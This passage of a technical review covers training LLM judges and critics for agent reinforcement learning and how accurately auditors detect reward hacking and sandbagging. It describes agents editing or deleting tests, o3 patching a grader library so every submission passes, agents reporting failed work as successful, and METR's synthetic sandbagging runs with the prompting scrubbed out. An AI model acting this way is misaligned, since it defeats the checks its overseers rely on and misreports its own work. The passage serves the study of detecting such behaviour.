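Here q is the teacher, π is the student, y is the whole attempt, C is the critique, and β is a constant, 0.1 in their experiments. If an attempt is 20 times as likely with the critique, r is about +0.30, and if it is a twentieth as likely, r is about −0.30. Training then minimizes

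−log σ(r⁺ − δ) − log σ(δ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the value for a successful attempt and r⁻ the value for a failed one. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and δ is the midpoint between the average values for successes and failures. The loss falls as successes rise above the midpoint and failures sink below it.

The teacher and student share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. The teacher's step runs once for every five student updates, and running it more or less often made the results worse. Li and colleagues also offer a proof that alternating between ideal versions of the two steps never makes the student worse, but the proof holds constant a term that changes with the student.

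The method solved 49.6 percent of the programming problems, compared with 47.3 percent for SDPO. On science questions, it worked even when the model critiqued its own failures, scoring 78.1 percent against SDPO's 74.9 percent. However, the model had the correct multiple-choice letter when it wrote these critiques, which makes diagnosing a mistake much easier, while Agent-RRM has to write its critiques without the correct answer.

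Plain outcome rewards sometimes work better. On mathematics, SDPO's training collapsed, and the new method only delayed the decline while GRPO stayed ahead. Li and colleagues suspect that imprecise feedback is especially harmful in strict derivations. With a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, GRPO reached 74.5 percent on the science questions and the new method 64.0 percent, presumably because such a model can't make much use of a critique. The extra step also lengthened training by 30 to 55 percent. None of these experiments involved agents on long tasks.

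A cheat would cause another problem here. The teacher learns what success is from the outcome, and attempt B counts as a success. The first step would therefore train the teacher to make B more likely even when its prompt includes a critique that describes the cheating, so the teacher would in effect learn to ignore the critique.

### Rewriting the agent's instructions

Critiques can also improve an agent without changing its weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use them to revise prompts. Their algorithm starts with a simple prompt and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

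1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the system on a few tasks.
2. Collect a score for each run, along with written feedback such as error messages or failed criteria.
3. Have a language model read the runs and the feedback and write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, add the prompt to the pool and test it on a larger set.

The algorithm favors revising prompts that do best on at least one task, and it more often picks those that lead on many. Always revising the prompt with the best average produced about half as much improvement, because the search got stuck early.

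The resulting prompts contain quite specific lessons. One prompt, for a system that answers questions by searching twice, includes an instruction for when the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region. The second query should then be about that region, for example the Madeira archipelago.

With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score on six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9 percent. GRPO reached 48.9 percent and used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38 percent to GEPA's 32. Most of the tasks had a few fixed stages, such as searching and then answering, so we can't assume the same reduction in runs for an agent that works for hundreds of steps.

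GEPA also needs a numerical score. It uses written feedback to revise prompts, but uses the score to choose which ones to keep. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that made a model fail. One prompt it found mixed irrelevant trivia into the instructions, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition problems from 76 to 10 percent.

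If a coding agent's score depended only on passing tests, GEPA could keep a prompt that recommends editing the tests. But a developer could read the prompt and delete that recommendation, which is much easier than removing the same behavior from a model's weights.

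## How are judges trained to write useful critiques?

Suppose a developer is training two judges on attempt B, in which the agent edited the tests, and a person has labeled the attempt a failure. One judge fails it because the agent changed a test at step 12, and the other because the closing message is too short. Both verdicts match the label, so if the developer rewards correct verdicts, both judges get the same reward. An agent that learned from the second critique would write longer messages and keep editing tests.

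A judge's verdicts are easy to check when someone knows the right answer, but its reasons are harder to check because few datasets record why an answer was good or bad. Developers have tried training judges to imitate a stronger model's critiques, to reach correct verdicts, to agree with human critics, and to write critiques that help an agent do better. Most experiments used chat answers or short math and code problems, and only the last approach has had a substantial test on agents.

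### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) measured how often judges give a correct verdict but a flawed critique. (This isn't the group behind Critic Rubrics.) The judges compared pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes human critiques, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each judge's critique against the human one. The critique was flawed for 26 percent of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44 percent from a small version of the reasoning judge RM-R1.

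In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It praised that answer's structure and called both answers accurate, while the human critique had pointed out historical errors in the other. These percentages may be too high, since a judge can make a valid point that the human left out. The models are also from 2025.

On math problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, because a guessed number is nearly always wrong. A judge that picks the better of two answers, however, is right half the time when it guesses. If it understands 60 percent of the pairs and guesses on the rest, it gets 80 percent of the verdicts right, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. A judge that decides whether an agent succeeded or failed can also be right by luck, since it too has only two options.

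Language models grade critiques poorly on their own, but do better when they have a human critique for comparison. On 49 critiques that researchers had labeled as correct or incorrect, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73 percent of the time, GPT-5 mini 49 percent, and GPT-4o mini 27 percent, which is below chance. When the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92, 86 and 73 percent, respectively. These differences are large, although the sample is tiny.

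### Imitating a stronger model

The simplest way to train a judge is to have a stronger model write critiques and teach a smaller model to reproduce them. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain why the better of two answers was better, and trained their judge on about 8,700 of these explanations. For *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an open model with 72 billion parameters wrote eight critiques of each pair of answers, and the researchers discarded those whose verdict didn't match the known label. Agent-RRM (Fan and colleagues) and the critic based on Critic Rubrics also learned from stronger models.

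Imitating explanations teaches judges something that verdicts alone don't. RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 79.2 percent on three tests of reward models after learning from explanations, compared with 76.6 percent after learning only the verdicts from the same examples.

The student also copies the teacher's blind spots. Discarding critiques with the wrong verdict doesn't remove those that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Asking a teacher to explain a verdict it has been given may make this worse, because it can produce an argument whether or not it would have reached that verdict itself. In the HelpSteer3 test, a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts had flawed critiques. If the explanations it wrote to train RM-R1 were no better, about a third of them were flawed too.

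Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher may hallucinate. Chen and colleagues say that judges trained by imitation often overfit to patterns in the examples, so they continue training them with reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning lets a judge find its own way of reasoning, as long as someone can check its verdicts. To make verdicts checkable, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) built 22,000 pairs of answers for *J1*, each with a known worse answer. For 5,000 math problems, the worse answer had the wrong final result. For 17,000 chat requests, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that instead, so its answer was a poor reply to the original.

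During training, the judge reasons in text, chooses the better of two answers, and gets a reward of 1 if that choice is correct. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, but the judge still learned useful habits, such as listing criteria, writing its own answer for comparison and rechecking its conclusions. On JudgeBench, a test with difficult pairs of answers, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0 percent, up from 48.6 percent before this training.

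Whitehouse and colleagues also measured how often a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model changed its verdict on 44 percent of the pairs in a test of correctness, so the reasons it gave for those verdicts can't have been decisive. Training on both orders lowered the share to 37 percent, and rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders lowered it to 29 percent.

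The second reward partly supervises the judge's reasons without anyone reading them, because guesses earn it less often. For the judge that understands 60 percent of the pairs, lucky guesses would make up 14 percent of the rewarded cases instead of 25 percent. But this reward can't detect when a judge always prefers the longer answer, because that judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

Another version of J1 sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It gets a reward if the better answer of a pair receives the higher score. This version is the most relevant to training agents, since GRPO needs a score for each attempt. It can't favor whichever answer comes first, but at 8 billion parameters it gave both answers the same score in 9 percent of pairs.

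RM-R1's second stage trains the judge much as J1 does, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The judge first classifies the request. For math or code, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 percent without training, 89.5 percent with verdict rewards alone, and 91.4 percent with the rubrics, request classification and imitation stage added.

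Chen and colleagues give an example of a judge trained with verdict rewards alone, without the imitation stage. Given two chatbots' lists of sickle cell disease symptoms, this judge chose the wrong list because it was relevant and well organized. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40 percent, and chose the other list, partly because its critique called "vision loss" untypical of the disease. But sickle cell disease can damage eyesight, so even in the paper's chosen example, the critique gives a doubtful reason for a correct verdict.

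CompassJudger-2 combines imitation with an extra penalty on the word that states the verdict:

max(0, 10 − log p(correct) + log p(wrong))

Here p is the probability that the judge assigns to a verdict. The penalty disappears only when the judge assigns the correct verdict about 22,000 times the probability of the wrong one. Adding the penalty raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average on four tests from 69.9 to 72.1 percent. It doesn't affect what the judge learns from the teacher about giving reasons.

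Zhang and colleagues tested whether their judge's critiques were useful by giving them to three small chat models, which then revised their answers. The models' average scores rose by 1.0 to 3.1 points. A judge can be good at picking the better answer and still give harmful advice. An earlier judge, RISE-Judge, reached 88 percent on RewardBench, but its critiques barely helped one model and lowered the other two models' scores by 1.7 and 2.2 points.

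When the judge assesses agents, the labels can also be wrong. If they come from a test suite, attempt B is labeled a success even though it cheats. Rewarding the judge for matching the labels would then train it to pass attempt B, and a filter like the one for CompassJudger-2 would discard every critique that failed the attempt.

### Rewarding agreement with human critics

Wang and colleagues reward the reasons directly. A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points from the judge's critique and from a human's critique of the same pair and measures how well they match. The reward is

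- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't match well enough,
- 1 + λ if both are good.

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. A critique with the wrong verdict gets no bonus, because such critiques are nearly always flawed too.

The match has to exceed an F1 of 0.5, calculated from recall (the share of the human's points that the judge also makes) and precision (the share of the judge's points that the human also made). Suppose a human critique of attempt B makes two points, that the agent edited a test and that its closing message is false. Here is how four critiques would do:

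| Judge's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both points and one quibble | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Yes |
| One of the points and two quibbles | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | No |
| Both points and 18 quibbles | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | No |
| One of the points ten times and two quibbles | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 | Yes |

The last two rows show hacks the researchers found. They first rewarded recall, and the judge learned to produce many critiques so that some would match the human's. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. F1 penalizes the excess critiques, but when training continued for long enough, the judge began to repeat the same critique. If the comparison counts every repetition, as in the table, a poor critique scores as a good one. The researchers then instructed the comparing model to check for repetition first.

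Before training, recall agreed with 94 percent of the 49 labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all the points, which was more than any other method the researchers tried. So a measure can be accurate on ordinary critiques and still fail once a judge is trained to raise it. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models.

Since human critiques are scarce, Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for pairs without a human critique. They kept updating MetaRM on the human critiques during training, because its accuracy declined when they left it unchanged. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

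The bonus improved the judge's verdicts modestly. The paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.8 percent on seven tests, compared with 61.6 percent for the same judge trained without the bonus. But the seven scores listed in the paper average 63.4 percent, which makes the gain 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

The critiques changed more. On the HelpSteer3 examples, the judge trained with human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while the judge rewarded only for verdicts used 1,633. The judge trained with human critiques also used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and words like "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

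The human-critique judge was also more useful for selecting solutions and training other models. When it picked the best of eight solutions to programming problems, 86 percent of its picks were correct. The figure was 75 percent for the verdict-only judge, slightly below the 77 percent for a single solution without a judge. The researchers then used each judge to train a chat model. Other language models rated the answers from the model trained with the human-critique judge as better in 52 percent of comparisons, worse in 39 percent, and tied in the rest.

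Doing the same for agents would be expensive because people take so long to annotate a trajectory. It might also discourage judges from finding new kinds of cheating. If the human reviewer missed the edited test, a judge that correctly flagged it would get a lower precision score.

### Rewarding critiques that help

A developer can instead test a critique by giving it to an agent and seeing whether the agent does better. *RL4F* (2023) did this early on with GPT-3. It left GPT-3 unchanged and trained a separate model to critique GPT-3's answers, rewarding the critic based on how good GPT-3's revised answers were.

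*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces CTRL, a method for training a model to critique code without critiques written or labeled by people. The critic first learns to write critiques using the results of running faulty programs. In the second stage, another model revises its program after reading a critique, a sandbox runs the revision, and reinforcement learning rewards critiques that lead to working code.

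This approach works only while the critic understands the agent's mistakes, and those change during training. An agent that is new to a simulated shop may not know how to use the search page, so general hints help. Later it may find the right product but choose the wrong size, and the same hints are useless. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, call this problem critic staleness. (They are a different group from the one that developed variational policy distillation.)

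Their method, ECHO, trains the critic and the agent together. Both start as the same small open model, but they are separate copies. Each round of training has these steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the environment scores the attempt from 0 to 1.
2. The critic reads the trajectory and the score and writes eight different critiques.
3. The agent starts the task again eight times, each time with one of the critiques in its prompt.
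4. The environment scores the eight new attempts.
5. GRPO updates the agent using those scores and the critic using a reward for improvement.

The critic's reward for a critique is

r = ln [ (1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1) ]

where s is the score of the first attempt and s′ the score of the attempt made with the critique. Li and colleagues chose a logarithm to give the critic more credit for fixing the last flaws in a nearly perfect attempt. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while going from 0.1 to 0.15 earns 0.05.

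But much of this difference disappears in training. All eight critiques concern the same first attempt, so s is the same for all of them and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation then puts large and small improvements on the same scale. The logarithm still affects the relative spacing of the eight scores. If three retries score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 is a fifth of the range in plain scores and almost two fifths after taking logarithms. On the two benchmarks with graded scores, using plain improvements instead lowered the smaller agent's scores by 3.3 and 4.3 points. On pass-or-fail tasks, the choice makes no difference.

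Li and colleagues tested ECHO on web shopping (WebShop), household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by searching (DeepSearch). These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 7.8 |
| GRPO without critiques | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
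| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

ECHO beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, but training took 11 to 25 percent longer. ECHO also did better with a 7-billion-parameter agent, averaging 79.0 compared with 74.1 for GRPO.

With a frozen critic, the average fell slightly below that of GRPO without critiques. Li and colleagues attribute this to staleness, meaning that the critic didn't keep up with the agent. But if they froze the critic from the start, as seems likely, it was also a small model that had never learned to write critiques for these tasks. The comparison would then not separate the effect of staleness from the effect of never training the critic. A clearer test would freeze the critic halfway through its training. The WebShop results do provide some evidence for staleness, since the agent with the frozen critic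 did well early on and then improved more slowly.

The researchers also tested a second attempt without a critique, a control missing from the Agent-RRM experiments. Late in training, the agent's second attempt at WebShop scored 7.5 points higher than its first with a critique and 0.2 points higher without one. On SciWorld, the gains were 3.8 and 0.3 points. The critiques clearly helped, although part of the gap may exist because ECHO updates the agent only on attempts that have a critique in the prompt.

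The critiques became more specific as the agent improved. Based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's classification, the share of critiques on WebShop that gave general advice fell from 62 to 9 percent, while the share that identified precise errors rose from 13 to 42 percent. The share of cases in which the agent resolved the criticized problem also rose, from 75 to 95 percent.

ECHO tests each critique with only one new attempt, so luck affects the critic's reward. Suppose a good critique gives the agent a 60 percent chance of success and a bad one gives it 40 percent. The good one gets the higher reward 36 percent of the time, the bad one 16 percent, and otherwise they tie. Good critiques still get higher rewards on average over many tasks, but a single reward is a noisy measure of a critique's quality.

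### A critic that already knows the score

The prompt for ECHO's critic includes the official score, so the critic doesn't have to work out whether an attempt failed. The prompt tells it to treat the score as "absolutely correct and final" and to return "none" if the score is perfect. The prompt also limits the critic to one or two general suggestions and forbids references to specific details of the run.

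The critic would therefore have nothing to report about attempt B, which passed the tests. If it ignored its instructions and led the agent to work honestly, the agent might produce attempt C, which fails a test. The critic's reward would then be ln(0.1/1.1), or about −2.40. After attempt C, a critique that led the agent to handle refunds correctly would earn +2.40, and so would one that led it to edit the failing test. Since editing a test is easier than fixing the code, the critique that led to the edit would succeed more often, and ECHO would train the critic to recommend cheating.

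Li and colleagues didn't test on hackable tasks, but they acknowledge that the critic may exploit flaws in the evaluator if the score is noisy, biased or incomplete. CTRL has the same weakness if the model can tamper with the sandbox's tests. A critic can also earn its reward by writing out the solution instead of explaining the mistake. ECHO's ban on details makes this harder, but it also rules out critiques that point to a specific step, such as step 12.

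Many tasks, such as writing a report for a client, have no official score. On such tasks, ECHO's critic would lack part of its input and the whole basis of its reward. ECHO's results show that a critic can explain a known failure, which is easier than discovering one. A language-model judge could supply the missing score, but then the agent and the critic would both learn to satisfy that judge. Li and colleagues suggest that a single model might eventually score attempts and write critiques. Unless something else checked its scores, that model would be grading the results of its own advice.

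### Who judges the judge?

Developers train judges because the agent's reward is unreliable, but the judge's own reward can be unreliable too. A second judge could check the first, but it would also need training. The same problem recurs with each added judge until a judge's reward depends on something its output can't influence.

J1 and RM-R1 reward a judge when its verdict matches a fixed label, so a persuasive critique can't earn reward for a wrong verdict. The judge can still earn reward by guessing or by using shortcuts in the data. J1's chat pairs may contain such a shortcut, since the worse answer responds to a different request. A judge could do well on these pairs by checking whether an answer is on topic, without learning much about quality.

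Human critiques are just as fixed, but the judge trained by Wang and colleagues learns from them through two other models. GPT-5 mini compares the judge's critiques with the human ones, and MetaRM predicts the result where no human critique exists. The flood and the repetition both exploited the comparison rather than the human critiques. Updating MetaRM on human critiques keeps it from drifting too far, but the comparison has no similar safeguard, so the researchers had to notice each hack and change the measure or its instructions.

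A judge trained only to imitate a teacher's critiques has no reward to hack. But it relies on the teacher's reasoning, and the only check on that reasoning is whether the teacher's verdicts were right.

CTRL and ECHO depend entirely on the program that scores the agent. This works well if the program measures the right thing, but if the agent can cheat the program, nothing in either method would correct the critic. Training critics against a model that tries to fool them could reveal some weaknesses, but someone still has to know which critiques were wrong.

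Correcting the labels may be the easiest place to start, because marking attempt B as a failure takes much less work than writing a critique of it. Looking for edited tests would then help a judge earn rewards for correct verdicts. The judge might still mark attempts with edited tests as failures for the wrong reason, so a developer would need at least some human critiques to check its reasons against.

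## How accurate are judges on real agent trajectories?

Developers often summarize a judge's accuracy as the share of its verdicts that are correct, which can hide the errors that matter most in training. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* used a test set of 62 τ-bench runs, 52 of which had failed. A judge that marked every run as failed without reading it would be right 84 percent of the time, but it would be useless for training because every attempt would get the same reward.

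A judge can over-credit a run by passing it when it failed, or it can fail a run that succeeded. The paper argues that over-crediting is worse in deployment because it leads to shipping a broken agent, while failing a successful run only requires a retry.

Training has a similar asymmetry. Suppose an agent fails a task eight times and the judge passes one of the attempts. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and the others −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a failure. If one attempt succeeds and the judge fails it along with the rest, all eight advantages are zero. The success is wasted, but the agent doesn't learn anything wrong. (This error isn't always harmless. If the judge passes another attempt in the group, the wrongly failed one gets a negative advantage.)

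It also matters whether the errors are spread evenly. Suppose the judge passes a share *a* of all successes and a share *b* of all failures, regardless of what the agent did. A behavior that truly succeeds with probability p then earns an average reward of

b + (a − b)p

As long as *a* is larger than *b*, more successful behavior still earns more reward, so evenly spread errors only weaken the signal. But if the judge's false passes are concentrated in one kind of failure, the agent can earn rewards by repeating that failure.

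*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy task in which a model replaces the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The program that scored the answers checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and wrong digits before them, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The researchers first showed a 0.5-billion-parameter model examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. The model's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. A judge that reliably passes one kind of failure would create the same incentive as this simple program.

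### Believing the agent's account

Agents often describe failures as successes. In one of the τ-bench runs, the booking tool returned a message that the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. In a second run, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading some tickets but never made the change. In a third, it promised that a certificate was available immediately, although it had never verified the order. A judge with a generic rubric passed all three runs with high confidence.

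Language models used as judges tend to favor long, fluent and confident text, as well as text they wrote themselves. In this experiment, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B was both agent and judge, so both biases could apply. Stronger models have similar problems. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

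The paper's remedy, RubricForge, gives the judge more specific instructions about what evidence to look for. It uses GEPA, the prompt-rewriting algorithm, to revise the judge's rubric instead of the agent's instructions:

1. The judge applies the current rubric to a few runs with known outcomes, starting with the generic rubric.
2. A language model reads the rubric, the runs that the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. It then writes a better rubric that describes visible evidence of success and failure.
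3. The judge applies the new rubric to a separate set of 26 labeled runs, to check that it also works on runs that didn't shape it.

The researchers had 85 labeled runs for the first two steps. After about 200 verdicts, they kept the rubric that did best on the separate set. The judge got 20 of those 26 runs right with this rubric, compared with 17 with the generic rubric. Only the rubric changed, and the judge couldn't query the shop's database when it assessed new runs.

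The new rubric has five criteria. The agent must authenticate the customer, verify the order, fulfill the request and get the customer's explicit confirmation, use its tools without errors, and communicate clearly. These were the results on the 62 test runs:

| Judge's instructions | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 |
| Generic rubric and four labeled example runs | 3 | 17 |
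| RubricForge | 2 | 6 |

Over-crediting fell by about a third, from 17.3 to 11.5 percent of failed runs, though the paper describes the drop as roughly half. Adding labeled examples to the prompt made the judge much more lenient.

All of the improvement comes from the three airline runs described above. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same rubric a quarter of the time, so this could easily be luck. The paper acknowledges that the gain in overall accuracy isn't statistically significant and presents the drop in over-crediting as its main finding. But both results come from the same three runs, so the evidence for the drop is no stronger.

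Even with the new rubric, only two of the eight runs that the judge passed had actually succeeded. In terms of the formula above, *a* is 0.20 and *b* is about 0.12. An agent that went from always failing to always succeeding would therefore raise its average reward from 0.12 to only 0.20. (With ten successes in the test set, the estimate of *a* is very rough.)

The judge correctly marked the flight booking as failed, but its reasoning was again questionable. The main criterion it cited was authentication, although the problem was the payment.

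Over-crediting varied a lot between tasks. With the generic rubric, the judge passed 7 of 16 failed airline runs but only 2 of 36 failed retail runs. On the WebShop shopping task, it passed 23 of 47 failed runs with the generic rubric and 22 with a rubric that RubricForge wrote for that task. The task-specific rubric ranked graded outcomes slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.37, but its scores were further from the true scores on average.

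I think it's sensible for a judge to check whether a tool call failed before accepting the agent's account. But this experiment gives only weak evidence that evolving a rubric makes judges do so. It also isn't evidence about current frontier models, which may not need to be reminded to check.

### Giving the judge tools

A better rubric doesn't help a judge if the record lacks the evidence it needs. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much judges improve when they can gather evidence themselves. According to the paper, most earlier benchmarks for judges, including AgentRewardBench (2025), gave the judge no way to interact with the agent's environment. The one exception in its comparison, DevAI, covers only one domain.

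AJ-Bench has 155 tasks and 516 labeled trajectories. The tasks involve searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing documents, spreadsheets and slides through a graphical interface. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed each agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state of its environment, which the judge could then inspect with tools. For the search tasks, the judge could look things up itself.

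In one example, an agent had to find the release date of the latest version of a technical report and answered August 9, 2025. A judge without tools replied that it couldn't confirm the date. A judge with a browser opened the report's page, found September 19, and rejected the answer.

Successful runs on the office tasks are usually shorter than failed ones, so a judge could do well just by counting steps. Shi and colleagues therefore included long successes and short failures.

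On average, tools raised the judges' F1 by 0.13, to 0.72. F1 here combines the share of passed runs that really succeeded with the share of successes that the judge passed. The direction of this result agrees with ProRe's on phone tasks, but 0.72 is less impressive than it may sound. Here is how three hypothetical judges would score on 100 successes and 100 failures:

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | F1 |
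|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 60 | 0.72 |
| Strict | 60 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Passes everything | 100 | 100 | 0.67 |

The lenient judge passes more than eight times as many failed trajectories as the strict one, but F1 doesn't show this difference. A developer choosing a judge for training would need to see the false positive and false negative rates separately.

AJ-Bench is in some respects easier than most real work, because Shi and colleagues removed ambiguous and subjective tasks, tasks whose answers change quickly, and applications that didn't behave the same way on every replay. But because of their budget, they gave tools to only two models, GPT-5 mini at a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2. Both date from 2025, so current judges might well do better.

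### Detecting cheats

A judge that looks for reward hacking must instead decide whether the agent cheated, which can happen whether or not its tests pass. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking into one format and tested six inexpensive language models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. Each model read a task and an agent's or chatbot's response, then estimated the probability of reward hacking.

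The best models were correct about 93 percent of the time. Their AUROC was 0.96, which means they gave a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response 96 percent of the time. False alarm rates ranged from 2 percent of clean responses for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

However, many of these examples were single answers. Only two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain agents that used tools over many turns. The four strongest models tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four. The share of hacks they caught fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points, so the drop in accuracy came largely from missed hacks. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in their tasks, labels and kinds of hacks, so the length and tool use of the runs may not be the cause. Another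 model, GPT-5 Nano, was more accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets. The test also excluded transcripts over 32,000 tokens, a length that an agent can easily exceed in a long coding task.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of cheating. The same four models correctly classified at least 98 percent of examples about tampering with the code that computes the reward. They were right 79 to 92 percent of the time on a category that includes editing tests, as attempt B did. They did worst, at 54 to 72 percent, on examples about manipulating the test environment, such as changing a timeout so that a slow program passes. That last category had at most 43 examples, so its figures are rough.

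Giving a judge more to read can make it less accurate. Removing the thinking from the transcripts raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered a stronger judge's from 0.98 to 0.95. Perhaps the small judge was more easily distracted or persuaded.

### The AI auditor study

Hall and Thompson tested stronger models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as auditors of agent logs. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused the task. They reran an earlier experiment on MALT and added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for real users.

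METR's MALT dataset (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, of which people reviewed 2,690. It covers two main kinds of misbehavior, and METR obtained the examples in quite different ways.

In 103 runs, an agent attempted a natural reward hack, meaning it tried to get around the rules of its task although nobody had told it to. For instance, an agent asked to make a training script run faster linked to the original model instead of training a new one.

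The examples of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, are mostly synthetic. METR searched its existing runs for natural cases and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model delete the mentions to make the sabotage look unprompted. METR warns that prompted examples are often obvious and that agents might use subtler strategies.

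When Hall and Thompson allowed false alarms on 5 percent of clean runs, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacks and around 80 percent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98 percent of the reward hacks and gives a range of 71 to 81 percent for sandbagging.

One hack that every auditor recognized came from OpenAI's o3. The agent had to build a system that solves programming problems, and noticed that it shared a software library with the grader. It changed a function in that library so that every submission would count as correct, and explained the plan in its reasoning.

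The 98 percent figure is based on few examples. If the test used all 103 hacks, the auditor missed about two. The sample probably favors obvious hacks, because METR found them by looking for suspicious scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. A hack that earned an ordinary score and left no such words in the log was less likely to enter the dataset, and would probably be harder for an auditor to catch.

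### When most flags are wrong

OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Although the judge catches 98 percent of hacks, false alarms outnumber catches because hacks are rare.

Suppose agents cheated in 200 of 10,000 runs, or 2 percent. A judge that catches 98 percent of cheats and raises false alarms on 3 percent of honest runs would flag 196 of the cheats and 294 of the 9,800 honest runs. Only 196 of its 490 flags, or 40 percent, would be right, which happens to be the same proportion as in the report.

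A rate of 2 percent is realistic for some kinds of misbehavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

In settings that tempt agents to cheat, the rate can be much higher. CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives cheating probabilities from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. With the same hypothetical judge, the share of correct flags depends heavily on the rate:

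| Share of runs with cheating | Cheats caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | about 20 | 299 | 6 percent |
| 2 percent | 196 | 294 | 40 percent |
| 11 percent | 1,078 | 267 | 80 percent |
| 78 percent | 7,644 | 66 | 99 percent |

As training makes an agent more honest, the judge's flags therefore become less reliable, even if the judge itself doesn't get any worse.

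*Counsel* cites a figure of two hours to annotate one SWE-bench trajectory. At that rate, people would need 980 hours to check 490 flagged runs, and would spend 588 of those hours on honest runs flagged by mistake. Checking all 10,000 runs would take 20,000 hours, so the judge still saves most of the work.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't practical where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but that they are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. An estimate doesn't require every flag to be right. If the judge's error rates are known, a developer can calculate

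true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

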